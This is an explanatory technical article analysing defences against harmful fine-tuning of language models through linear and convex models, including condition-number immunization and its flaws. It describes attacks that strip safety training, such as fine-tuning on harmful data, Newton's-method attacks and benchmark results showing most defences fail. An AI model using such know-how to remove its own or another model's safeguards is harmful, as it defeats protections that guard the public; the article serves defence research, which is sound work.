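# Linear and convex models as a way to analyse defences against harmful fine-tuning

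## Fine-tuning defences and the linear setting used to analyse them

Developers train large language models in two broad stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives a model its general abilities and a good deal of knowledge that could help someone do harm. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt the model to a particular job. It can undo the refusals while leaving the knowledge in place. *Harmful fine-tuning* is further training that, deliberately or accidentally, gives a model harmful behaviour or removes its safeguards. A *fine-tuning defence* is a change to a model, or to how its developer trains it, meant to keep later fine-tuning from making the model harmful.

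Researchers have proposed dozens of these defences, and the evidence for nearly all of them is experimental. Proofs are scarce because nobody can exactly solve a deep network's training dynamics. A smaller body of work therefore proves results about models simple enough to solve, mostly linear ones, and then checks whether the results hold in real networks.

### Three situations a defence has to cope with

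Models with public weights are the hardest to defend. Anyone can download them and train them on any data, with any optimizer and learning rate, and the developer can defend them only before release. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) limits the attacker only by a compute budget, which it assumes is too small to train a comparable model from scratch. Without that assumption, no defence would matter, because the attacker would not need the released model.

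In a fine-tuning service, by contrast, the company keeps the weights and trains the model on data that customers upload. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the upload as a mixture in which a share *p* of the examples is harmful and the rest is ordinary. The customer controls only the data, while the provider sets the algorithm and the learning rate, can filter the upload, and can try to repair the model afterwards. Some customers might poison the data on purpose, for instance to expose the provider to legal liability, but Huang, Hu and colleagues think it is more common for customers to simply fail to filter their data. When they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a sentiment-classification task mixed with harmful examples, harmfulness rose with *p* while accuracy on the customer's task barely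 changed, so a provider who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Setting *p* = 0 gives the third situation, in which harmless fine-tuning weakens the safeguards by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this early on and found the damage smaller than with harmful data, but it can still be large. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that complied with almost no harmful requests and trained them on 100 harmless examples. Compliance rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives maths tutoring as an example of a task that can weaken safeguards in this way. But Huang and colleagues saw little change in harmfulness after training on the sentiment data alone, at a learning rate they had chosen partly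 because it kept harmfulness down.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a *safety regime*, with no adversary, from a *security regime*, with a motivated one. Slowing harmful training may be enough to prevent accidents, but an attacker who knows about the slowdown will look for a way around it, so a theorem about the security regime can assume much less.

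### What a successful defence would have to achieve

*Immunization* means preparing a model before release so that it is hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks but still easy to fine-tune on others. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* breaks this into four conditions, which are also the properties a proof would have to address. Here, M is the original model, M\* is the immunized one, and a subscript *t* is the number of training steps since release. The function *f* is a measure of harmfulness, and φ is the highest value the defender will accept.

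*Resistance* comes in a strong and a weak form. Strong resistance requires

f(M\*ₜ) ≤ φ for every t,

however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance requires only that harmfulness stay below φ for some number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget.

*Stability* requires that g(M\*₀) ≈ g(M₀) at release, where *g* measures performance on harmless tasks. Resistance without stability is easy to achieve, because a developer can make a model very hard to misuse by destroying its capabilities.

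*Generalization* is necessary because the defender does not have the attacker's data. A defence built from one set of harmful examples must work against a separate set from the same domain. A more ambitious goal is for it to work against examples from a different domain, such as when a developer immunizes a model against toxic text and the attacker trains it on harmful question answering.

*Trainability* requires M\* to learn a harmless task about as well as M does, in about the same number of steps. The paper treats this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But without it, well-meaning users would have a reason to remove the defence.

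Researchers test defences on language models by attacking them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 training configurations and kept the most damaging. Harm was measured with StrongREJECT, which rates how fully and convincingly a model answers forbidden requests, from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% in relative terms, because a model that has lost its abilities poses little threat. All 21 models ended with a worst-case harm score above 0.74. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against roughly 0.45 for the undefended original. Results also depend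 heavily on how strong the attack is. A defence named Booster, tuned for a weakened attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, cut one model's harm score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but failed against the full-strength version. Some attacks don't use fine-tuning at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that well-known attacks of this kind raised success rates against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

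Tests of this kind can show that a defence fails, but not that it will hold against the next attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore called for theoretical guarantees, such as a bound on the number of samples an attacker needs to undo a defence. Two years later, Rosati and colleagues (2026) wrote that no existing method offered such a guarantee.

### The linear model and its error recursion

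The easiest place to look for a guarantee is a model whose training one can solve by hand. A *linear model* is a model whose output is a linear function of the parameters that training adjusts. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, the targets in a vector y and the parameters in a vector w. The predictions are Xw, and the squared loss is

ℓ(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖².

Its gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y). The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature of the loss in each direction, and here it is

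H = XᵀX.

H does not depend on w, so the curvature stays the same throughout training. H also does not depend on the targets y, so two datasets with the same inputs and opposite targets, one harmful and one harmless, have identical curvature. A defence that works through curvature alone therefore cannot distinguish between them.

The *singular values* of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. For this H, they are the curvatures along those directions. The largest is σmax, the smallest is σmin, and their ratio κ = σmax/σmin is the *condition number*. A loss is *strongly convex* if it curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed positive amount. Here that means σmin > 0, and the loss then has a single minimum, w\*. The *smoothness constant* L limits how fast the gradient can change. In general, L is at least the largest curvature,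 and for the linear model with squared loss it equals σmax.

Strong convexity requires at least as many training examples as trained parameters, so it does not hold when someone fine-tunes billions of weights on a hundred examples.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a little way down the slope, with a step size, or learning rate, η:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇ℓ(w(t)).

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so Hw\* = Xᵀy. Substituting this into the gradient gives ∇ℓ(w) = Hw − Xᵀy = H(w − w\*). Now write e(t) = w(t) − w\* for the remaining error and subtract w\* from both sides of the update:

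e(t+1) = e(t) − ηHe(t) = (I − ηH)e(t).

Each step multiplies the error by the same matrix, I − ηH, so the error after t steps is e(t) = (I − ηH)ᵗe(0).

For a single parameter with H = 4 and η = 0.1, the multiplier is 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. An error of 1 becomes 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.216, and after ten steps about 0.006. The excess loss (the loss above its minimum) is ½ × 4 × e², where e is the error, so it shrinks faster, to 0.36 of its previous value at each step. The step size matters as much as the curvature. With η = 0.25, the multiplier is zero and training finishes in one step. With η = 0.5, the multiplier is −1 and the parameter keeps jumping from one side of the minimum to the other. With any larger η, the error grows at every step. With several parameters, gradient descent reliably reduces the loss only if η is below 2/σmax.

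Suppose a second parameter has curvature 0.04. At η = 0.1 its multiplier is 0.996, so 67% of its error remains after 100 steps, long after the first parameter has converged. The attacker can't speed this up much by raising η, because the first parameter, which has higher curvature, would diverge. Condition-number immunization, the first defence with a linear theory behind it, is designed to create this kind of gap in curvature.

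### Why researchers start here

The linear setting is attractive because it can be solved in closed form. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare solvable models of learning to the harmonic oscillator in physics, a simple system from which researchers learn what mechanisms to look for in complicated ones. *Why Momentum Really Works* makes a similar case for the convex quadratic, the bowl-shaped loss that a linear model with squared loss produces, because it can be solved and still reproduces an optimizer's local behaviour on real problems. However, fine-tuning that moves far from its starting point may leave the region where a quadratic describes the loss well.

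The linear setting also allows a precise definition of "hard to fine-tune". Early work on immunizing image generators compared picture quality after a fixed number of fine-tuning steps, without defining the term. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines it by an inequality between condition numbers. The paper assumes that the attacker uses *linear probing*, which trains only a final linear layer on top of a frozen feature extractor. With squared loss, the recursion above is therefore exact for linear probing, even when the frozen part is a deep network.

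Their setting also shows how much resistance is possible. If the feature extractor is an invertible matrix θ, the features are Xθ, and a final layer w on top of them computes the same predictions as the weights θw applied to the raw inputs. Zheng and colleagues use this to show that the immunized extractor does not worsen performance on the original task. The same algebra applies to the harmful task, so immunization does not change the lowest harmful loss the attacker can reach, and gradient descent with a suitable step size eventually gets there. If the model at that minimum is harmful, strong resistance is impossible, and the defender can only increase the number of steps the attacker needs.

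A third reason is that when a defence fails in the linear setting, one can see why. The recursion assumes plain gradient descent. If the attacker instead uses Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, then e(1) = e(0) − H⁻¹He(0) = 0, and training that would have taken thousands of steps takes one. The defence failed because the assumption of plain gradient descent no longer held. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends Newton's method as a test for defences whose guarantees assume gradient-based training. When a defence fails on a language model, the cause is harder to identify, because possible causes include the optimizer, the learning rate, the data, the architecture and the theory.

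### Four settings that are easy to confuse

"Linear" and "convex" get used loosely in this literature, and results do not transfer automatically from one setting to another.

| Setting | Output linear in the trained parameters | Training loss convex | Hessian constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, squared loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model, other convex loss | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
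| Stack of linear layers | No | No | No |
| First-order approximation of a deep network | Yes, by construction | Yes, if the loss is convex in the outputs | Yes, with squared loss |

Logistic regression is the standard example of a convex loss that is not quadratic. The model is linear, but the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move, so inequalities based on the smallest and largest curvature along the training path replace the exact recursion. Certified data removal, which proves that a model has effectively forgotten particular training examples, relies mainly on such losses.

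A stack of linear layers computes a single linear map from input to output, but its training error is not a convex function of the weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, reduce the problem to two weights, a and b, that must multiply to a target s, with an error proportional to (s − ab)². When s = 1, both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give zero error, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), does not, whereas a convex function can never rise between two of its minima. Gradient descent from small weights stays on a long plateau and then drops quickly to the solution, which never happens in a linear model with squared loss. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten leaves ab the same but changes the curvature around the new point. A change of the weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a *reparameterization*.

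The *first-order approximation* treats a deep network's outputs as linear in the change of its parameters from the starting point θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The network can still be highly nonlinear in its input x. The course of training is determined by the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), the matrix of inner products between the output gradients of different examples. If K is the NTK over the training set and r is the vector of prediction errors, gradient descent on squared loss gives r(t+1) = (I − ηK)r(t), which is the same recursion written for prediction errors. An off-diagonal entry of K measures how much a step on one example changes the output on another, which is the effect of interest when harmless training disturbs refusals. The *Fisher information matrix* is computed from similar gradients and measures how strongly a model's output distribution responds to small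 parameter changes in each direction. For a linear model with Gaussian noise of unit variance, it equals H.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the training run. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language-model fine-tuning stays close to the linear regime, but point out that a linearized network cannot learn new internal features. A theorem about the approximation therefore applies to fine-tuning that leaves the network's internal features mostly unchanged.

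### Upper and lower bounds on what remains

For strongly convex losses in general there is no closed form, only bounds. The best known, for gradient descent with step size 1/σmax, is

‖w(t) − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w(0) − w\*‖².

This is an upper bound on the error left after t steps, which is useful to someone who wants training to succeed. A large κ makes the bound fall slowly, but this doesn't assure a defender that training will be slow, because the actual error can fall much faster. Take the two parameters from before, with curvatures 4 and 0.04, so that κ = 100. After 100 steps the bound still allows about 37% of the initial squared error. But if the starting point is wrong only along the steep direction, gradient descent with η = 1/4 removes the entire error in the first step. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the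 earlier condition-number argument and derives lower bounds to go with the upper one.

Measuring a defence by the number of steps an attacker needs has the same problem. Rosati and colleagues (2026) describe a defence as something that increases this number, and quote a classical result for Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. On a convex loss with smoothness constant L, the method is guaranteed to get within ε of the minimum after about √(2L‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²/ε) steps. That many steps are sufficient, but they are necessary, up to a constant, only for the worst such loss function, which the released model's loss need not resemble.

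A defender needs a lower bound, a proof that *at least* so much harmful loss remains after t steps. The linear model shows what goes into one. Let cᵢ be the initial error along the direction with curvature σᵢ. The excess loss after t steps is exactly the sum of the terms ½σᵢ(1 − ησᵢ)²ᵗcᵢ². None of them is negative, so any single one is a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ ½σᵢ(1 − ησᵢ)²ᵗcᵢ².

This bound decays very slowly for a flat direction, which helps the defender. But it is useless if cᵢ is zero, and because σᵢ multiplies the expression, a very flat direction preserves only a small amount of loss. The bound also depends on η. A fine-tuning provider sets η and needs the bound to hold only for that value, whereas a developer who releases weights needs it to hold for every value an attacker might try.

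## Slowing harmful training by worsening its condition number

The two-parameter example above trained slowly because one direction was a hundred times flatter than the other. Zheng and colleagues try to create such a gap deliberately, but only for a harmful task. In a conference talk, they give the motivating example of a developer who accidentally trains an image generator on unwanted data, such as a painter's work, and erases the style before publishing the weights. If a user then tries to fine-tune the style back in, the developer wants that training to be slow.

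### The setting and the definition

The useful task, which Zheng and colleagues call the pre-training task, has inputs X_P, and the harmful task has inputs X_H. The feature extractor is a square matrix θ that maps an input with D entries to a feature vector with D entries. The attacker fits a linear probe w to the harmful targets Y_H by gradient descent on the squared loss ‖X_Hθw − Y_H‖².

The matrix X_Hθ now plays the role that X played in the plain linear model. Apart from a constant factor, which cancels from the condition number, the Hessian is

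H_H(θ) = (X_Hθ)ᵀ(X_Hθ) = θᵀK_Hθ, where K_H = X_HᵀX_H.

K_H is the covariance matrix of the harmful inputs (K no longer stands for the neural tangent kernel). Similarly, the useful task's Hessian is H_P(θ) = θᵀK_Pθ. The developer can't control K_H because the attacker supplies the harmful data. The developer can choose θ, but θ appears in both Hessians, so changing it for one task also affects the other.

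Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if its extractor θ meets three conditions, where I is the identity matrix and stands for using the raw inputs with no extractor at all:

- (a) Linear probing on the harmful task is much worse conditioned than on the raw inputs: κ(H_H(θ)) ≫ κ(H_H(I)).
- (b) Linear probing on the useful task is no worse conditioned than on the raw inputs: κ(H_P(θ)) ≤ κ(H_P(I)).
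- (c) With a suitable final layer, the model does about as well on the useful task as a model trained without immunization.

Any invertible θ satisfies (c) exactly. Of the four general conditions for immunization, (a) corresponds to weak resistance, (b) to trainability and (c) to stability. The definition omits the fourth, generalization, because it evaluates θ on the same harmful inputs that the developer used to build θ. It sets no threshold for "≫", and a large κ does not by itself make training slow.

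If probing on the extractor's features is harder than probing on the raw inputs, as condition (a) requires, the attacker would do better to ignore the extractor. In the linear model this takes no extra work, since the attacker already has the raw inputs. The definition excludes this option only by assuming that the attacker trains on the frozen features. That assumption is more natural for a deep network, where the attacker downloads the model for its features and a linear layer on raw pixels would perform badly.

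### A formula for the curvatures, and when it holds

To explain when immunization is possible, Zheng and colleagues give a formula for the singular values of the Hessian. It uses the singular value decomposition θ = UΣVᵀ, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Let sᵢ be the stretch factors and uᵢ the columns of U, and let γⱼ and qⱼ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K. Their Proposition 3.2 gives the i-th singular value of θᵀKθ as

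σᵢ = Σⱼ (sᵢ (uᵢᵀqⱼ) √γⱼ)².

The sum over j simplifies, because Σⱼ γⱼ(uᵢᵀqⱼ)² is just uᵢᵀKuᵢ. The formula is therefore σᵢ = sᵢ² uᵢᵀKuᵢ.

Substituting the decomposition into the Hessian gives something slightly different. In the basis formed by the columns of V, the Hessian is

VᵀHV = ΣUᵀKUΣ,

and its entry in row i and column k is sᵢsₖ uᵢᵀKuₖ. The formula gives only the diagonal entries of this matrix. The squares of all the entries of a symmetric matrix add up to the squares of its eigenvalues, so the diagonal entries can equal the eigenvalues only if everything off the diagonal is zero. For an invertible θ, that requires every uᵢ to be an eigenvector of K.

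The gap is in the proof in Appendix B.1. The proof expresses the Hessian as VMMᵀVᵀ, factors M into a diagonal matrix and a matrix O by dividing each row of M by its length, and then assumes that O is orthonormal. The rows of O have length one, but rows i and k are perpendicular only when uᵢᵀKuₖ = 0, which is again the special case.

For example, let K have 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it, and let θ = diag(1, 2). The Hessian then has rows (2, 2) and (2, 8). The formula gives singular values of 8 and 2, so κ = 4. The true values are about 8.61 and 1.39, so κ ≈ 6.2. Any error in the formula understates κ, because the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix lie between its smallest and largest eigenvalues.

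The algorithm that Zheng and colleagues propose does not use the formula. Their account of which tasks a developer can immunize against does.

### Aligned data can still be immunized

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the formula that the strength of immunization depends on the angles between the singular vectors of K_P and those of K_H. In the extreme case where the two datasets' singular vectors, sorted by singular value, all coincide, they write that no θ can both maximize the harmful condition number and minimize the useful one.

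The following example, which is not from the paper, has this alignment. Let K_P = diag(100, 1) and K_H = diag(4, 1), so that both datasets vary most along the first coordinate and least along the second. Let θ = diag(1, 10), which stretches the second coordinate tenfold and so multiplies the curvature along it by 100.

| | Useful task | Harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | diag(100, 1), κ = 100 | diag(4, 1), κ = 4 |
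| With θ = diag(1, 10) | diag(100, 100), κ = 1 | diag(4, 100), κ = 25 |

The stretch makes the useful data equally steep in both directions, whereas before the second direction was 100 times flatter than the first. In the harmful data the second direction was only 4 times flatter, so the same stretch overcorrects and leaves the first direction 25 times flatter than the second. The useful task's condition number therefore falls from 100 to 1, the best possible value, while the harmful task's rises about sixfold, from 4 to 25. Since θ is invertible, condition (c) also holds.

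Condition (b) allows a larger increase if sixfold seems too small to count as "≫". With θ = diag(1, 100), the harmful task reaches κ = 2,500, while the useful task is back at κ = 100, no worse than on the raw inputs.

The statement in the paper is still literally true, but it is true of all data, whether or not the singular vectors line up. No invertible θ maximizes κ(H_H), because a developer can always increase it by stretching one direction further.

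### How far apart the two condition numbers can get

When K_P and K_H are both invertible, a short derivation gives the real limit. Take any direction v in the space of final-layer weights and let u = θv. The harmful curvature along v, divided by the useful curvature along v, is

vᵀH_Hv / vᵀH_Pv = uᵀK_Hu / uᵀK_Pu.

The right-hand side depends only on the data and on u. For any u, it lies between μmin and μmax, the smallest and largest eigenvalues of K_P⁻¹K_H. So in every direction the harmful curvature is at most μmax times the useful curvature and at least μmin times it. The same must hold for the extremes: the largest harmful curvature is at most μmax times the largest useful one, and the smallest is at least μmin times the smallest useful one. Dividing the first by the second gives

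κ(H_H) ≤ (μmax/μmin) · κ(H_P),

for every invertible θ. The factor μmax/μmin, written ρ from here on, measures how differently the two datasets are shaped. Once κ(H_H) has reached ρ times κ(H_P), the developer can raise it further only by making the useful task worse too.

Setting θ = K_P^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the useful covariance matrix, attains the limit. This gives H_P = I, so κ(H_P) = 1. The harmful Hessian then has the same eigenvalues as K_P⁻¹K_H, so κ(H_H) = ρ. Statisticians call this transformation whitening. In the example, θ = diag(1, 10) is the whitening transformation up to an overall scale, with K_P⁻¹K_H = diag(0.04, 1) and ρ = 25.

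Alignment lowers the limit but does not rule out immunization. If the harmful data in the example varied most along the second coordinate, with K_H = diag(1, 4), then K_P⁻¹K_H would be diag(0.01, 4) and ρ would rise from 25 to 400.

Immunization is impossible in two other cases. In the first, K_H is a multiple of K_P, so ρ = 1 and the two condition numbers are equal whatever the developer does. This includes any two tasks that use the same inputs with different labels. In the second, the useful dataset is already perfectly conditioned, with K_P = I. Then ρ = κ(K_H), and condition (b) requires κ(H_P) to stay at 1, so the harmful task can never become worse conditioned than it was on the raw inputs. The developer needs some imbalance in the useful data, because a θ that corrects it can also unbalance the harmful data.

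Zheng and colleagues measure success by the *relative immunization ratio*, or RIR:

RIR = [κ(H_H(θ)) / κ(H_H(I))] ÷ [κ(H_P(θ)) / κ(H_P(I))].

The first bracket is the factor by which the extractor worsens the conditioning of the harmful task, and the second is the same factor for the useful task. Good immunization makes the first large and the second small. The limit above also caps this ratio. Since κ(H_H(I)) = κ(K_H) and κ(H_P(I)) = κ(K_P),

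RIR ≤ ρ · κ(K_P) / κ(K_H).

In the example, the cap is 25 × 100 / 4 = 625, and both extractors reach it. The RIR is therefore the same for θ = diag(1, 10), which makes the useful task easy and the harmful task moderately hard, and for θ = diag(1, 100), which leaves the difficulty of the useful task unchanged and makes the harmful task very hard.

### The two regularizers

Zheng and colleagues train θ by gradient descent instead of using the closed-form solution. They add *regularizers*, extra terms in the training loss, to push the two condition numbers in opposite directions.

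The first comes from earlier work by Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), who wanted to make matrices better conditioned. For a matrix S with singular values σᵢ,

R_well(S) = ½ (σmax² − mean of the σᵢ²).

It is zero when all the singular values are equal, which means κ = 1, and positive otherwise. Zheng and colleagues add a counterpart that rewards bad conditioning:

R_ill(S) = 1 / [½ (mean of the σᵢ² − σmin²)].

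It gets smaller as the smallest singular value falls further below the rest.

Neither regularizer measures κ itself, and R_ill can be a poor proxy for it. Doubling a matrix doubles all its singular values and leaves κ unchanged, but it divides R_ill by four because the bracket in R_ill becomes four times larger. For example, S = diag(2, 1) and S = diag(4, 2) both have κ = 2, but R_ill is 1.33 for the first and 0.33 for the second. Training can therefore reduce R_ill just by making θ larger. Doubling a matrix multiplies R_well by four, so when both regularizers act on the same θ, their effects on its overall scale at least partly offset each other.

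Conversely, κ can grow while R_ill barely changes. For S = diag(1, ε), the condition number 1/ε grows without limit as ε shrinks, but R_ill only falls towards 4. The paper claims that R_ill is zero if and only if κ is infinite, but its proof keeps the smallest singular value fixed and positive, so κ can become infinite there only if the largest singular value does.

Zheng and colleagues also prove a bound that connects the two quantities:

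1 / log κ(S) ≤ σmax² · R_ill(S).

Rescaling S does not change the right-hand side, which solves the first problem. But the bracket in R_ill, including its factor of ½, is always less than half of σmax², so the right-hand side is always greater than 2. The bound is correct, but at best it therefore shows that log κ is at least ½, or that κ is at least about 1.65, which does not assure a defender that κ is large.

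The gradient of R_ill is more useful than its value. A gradient step on S leaves the singular vectors unchanged, shrinks the smallest singular value and enlarges all the others by a common factor. Starting from diag(2, 1), a step half the maximum permitted size gives diag(3, 0.5), which raises κ from 2 to 6. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the smallest singular value is unique, every step within the permitted range increases κ.

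### The algorithm and what its theorem guarantees

The developer cannot take such a step on the Hessian directly, because only θ is adjustable. By the chain rule, the gradient of either regularizer with respect to θ is 2KθG, where G is its gradient with respect to H. Following that gradient would generally rotate the Hessian's singular vectors, and the simple argument above would fail. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the gradient by K⁻¹ first. The update becomes

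θ′ = θ − 2ηθG = θ(I − 2ηG),

and the new Hessian is

θ′ᵀKθ′ = (I − 2ηG) H (I − 2ηG).

G has the same singular vectors as H, so a step leaves them unchanged and changes each curvature σᵢ to σᵢ(1 − 2ηgᵢ)², where gᵢ is the eigenvalue of G in that direction. For R_ill, gᵢ is positive for the smallest curvature and negative for the rest, so a small step reduces the smallest curvature and increases the others. For R_well, gᵢ is positive only for the largest curvature, so a small step reduces it and increases the others.

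The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Update the useful task's final layer ω by a gradient step on its ordinary training loss.
2. Compute H_P = θᵀK_Pθ and H_H = θᵀK_Hθ for the current extractor.
3. Update θ with the sum of three terms: the gradient of the ordinary loss, K_P⁻¹ times the gradient of R_well(H_P), and K_H⁻¹ times the gradient of R_ill(H_H). Two constants, λ_P and λ_H, set the weights of the regularizers.

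The algorithm needs the harmful inputs but not their labels, since the Hessian does not depend on the labels. To implement it, Zheng and colleagues insert a layer that multiplies the gradient by the inverse covariance matrix during the backward pass, so standard software can perform the whole update at once.

Their main theorem is about step 3 and assumes a small enough step size. An update with the R_well term alone lowers κ(H_P) if the largest singular value of H_P is unique, and an update with the R_ill term alone raises κ(H_H) if the smallest singular value of H_H is unique. The theorem does not give the size of either change, so κ(H_H) could rise at every step and still level off at a modest value.

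The stated limits on the step size also need correcting. With K_P = diag(100, 1) and θ = I, the theorem allows any η below 0.02 for the R_well update. But η = 0.0099 overshoots, reducing the largest curvature from 100 to 0.01 while raising the other from 1 to about 1.02, so κ rises from 100 to 102. Any η below about 0.009 lowers κ in this example, so the theorem holds with a stricter limit. The limit for the R_ill update contains an algebra error. Its denominator should be (1 − 2/k)σmin, where k is the rank of H_H, not 1 − 2σmin/k. Neither error affects the conclusion that sufficiently small steps work.

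Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation. Their algorithm applies both regularizers together with the ordinary loss, and they write that the guarantees "may not linearly combine as such". If K_H = K_P, the guarantees cannot combine at all, because the two Hessians are identical and no update can raise the condition number of one while lowering that of the other. In practice, they rely on tuning λ_P and λ_H to balance the two regularizers.

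The theorem also covers only the developer's training before release. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* argues that the protection from such regularizers is not guaranteed to persist. Under linear probing, θ stays frozen, so the Hessian cannot change, but the theorem does not cover an attacker who also trains θ.

When the extractor is linear and the covariance matrices are invertible, whitening reaches the best possible RIR in one calculation, with no regularizers or step sizes to tune. The algorithm is more useful where no such formula exists, such as for the deep image classifiers that Zheng and colleagues also apply it to.

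### Results on house prices and handwritten digits

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on linear extractors, where their definition applies directly. They compared it with three baselines. The first minimizes R_ill on the harmful task and ignores the useful task. The second is IMMA, the 2024 method from the early work on image generators. It simulates an attacker who trains θ on the harmful task, then adjusts the starting θ so that the harmful loss after this training is high and the useful loss is low. The third minimizes κ(H_P) − κ(H_H) directly by gradient descent, without either regularizer.

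The regression experiment used a public dataset of house sales with 79 input features. Zheng and colleagues split the houses by zoning category. Houses zoned RL formed the harmful dataset, with sale price as the target, and the rest formed the useful dataset, with lot area as the target. For the classification experiment, they built ten binary tasks from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and tried all 90 ordered pairs of a useful and a harmful task.

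The table gives each method's two condition numbers as multiples of their values for the raw inputs, along with the resulting RIR. The house-price figures are averages over five random seeds, and the MNIST figures over three seeds and all 90 pairs.

| Method | House prices: harmful κ | House prices: useful κ | House prices: RIR | MNIST: harmful κ | MNIST: useful κ | MNIST: RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
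| R_ill only | × 90.0 | × 72.4 | 1.2 | × 14.8 | × 8.7 | 1.9 |
| IMMA | × 7.1 | × 3.5 | 2.0 | × 4.5 | × 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Direct optimization of κ | × 1.5 | × 0.016 | 92.6 | × 3.2 | × 0.76 | 69.7 |
| Proposed method | × 18.9 | × 0.053 | 356.2 | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | 70.0 |

Used by itself, R_ill damaged the harmful task most in both experiments, but on house prices it damaged the useful task nearly as much. This is roughly what one would expect from the eigenvalue limit, because nothing in that baseline keeps κ(H_P) low while κ(H_H) rises.

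On house prices, the proposed method's RIR was 356, almost four times the 92.6 from direct optimization, but this ratio understates the difference in protection. Direct optimization raised the harmful task's condition number by only about 50%, which hardly satisfies condition (a). Nearly all of its RIR came from making the useful task easier. The proposed method raised the harmful task's condition number about 19-fold and lowered the useful task's by about the same factor. Zheng and colleagues had no upper limit to compare the 356 with. If both covariance matrices are invertible, the cap derived above would show how much room for improvement remains.

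They also ran the attack itself on the house-price data and tracked the squared distance between the attacker's weights and the optimum. At each step they chose the learning rate that reduced the loss most, since a poorly chosen fixed rate could hide the effect of conditioning. With the proposed extractor, harmful training converged more slowly than on the raw inputs, and useful training converged faster. Direct optimization had the same two effects but slowed harmful training less. R_ill alone and IMMA slowed training on both tasks.

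On MNIST, the average RIR was about 70 for both the proposed method and direct optimization, but the standard deviation was 3.3 for the proposed method and 54 for direct optimization. Zheng and colleagues counted the proposed method as successful on all 90 pairs, while direct optimization failed on 32. They attribute the erratic results of direct optimization to its sensitivity to the random starting point. IMMA succeeded on one pair, and R_ill alone succeeded on none.

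These experiments do not test the monotonicity theorem closely. According to the appendix, Zheng and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, instead of plain gradient descent. Their code also adds a small multiple of the identity to the covariance matrix before inverting it. MNIST requires some such correction because many pixels near the border have the same value in every image, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The main text and appendix also give conflicting settings, so anyone repeating the work will have to choose between them. The main text gives 100 passes through the house-price data and the appendix gives 1,000, and their learning rates for MNIST differ.

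## When a large condition number slows training and when it does not

The classical convergence rate for a task with condition number κ, (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ, is only an upper bound on the remaining squared error, and how far the actual error falls below it depends on where training starts. Zheng and colleagues took this rate to mean that training is slower when κ is larger, so they set out to raise κ for the harmful task.

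### One condition number, two starting points

Let H = diag(1, 0.001), so κ = 1,000, and let the step size be 1, which is 1/σmax. Each step multiplies the error e₁ in the steep direction by 0 and the error e₂ in the flat direction by 0.999. The excess loss is ½(e₁² + 0.001e₂²).

If the errors in both directions start at 1, the excess loss is 0.5005. One step removes the error in the steep direction and leaves an excess loss of about 0.0005. If only the flat direction starts with an error, the same step barely reduces the excess loss.

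| Starting error | Excess loss left after one step | Squared distance left after one step | Steps to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1% | 49.9% | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 99.8% | 99.8% | about 346 |

The classical rate is the same for both rows and guarantees only that at most 99.9% of the squared distance remains after one step. This bound is loose even for the slow start, where the squared distance halves in about 346 steps, compared with 693 under the bound.

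The first row also shows that distance and loss can differ greatly as measures of an attacker's progress. In a linear model the excess loss equals ½‖X(w − w\*)‖², which measures how far the model's predictions on the training inputs are from the best achievable ones. After one step the predictions are very close to the best achievable, although half the squared distance from w to w\* remains. Zheng and colleagues tracked distance when they ran their attack on the house-price data. This could overstate the protection, unless the attacker later uses the model on inputs that vary much more along the flat direction than the training inputs did.

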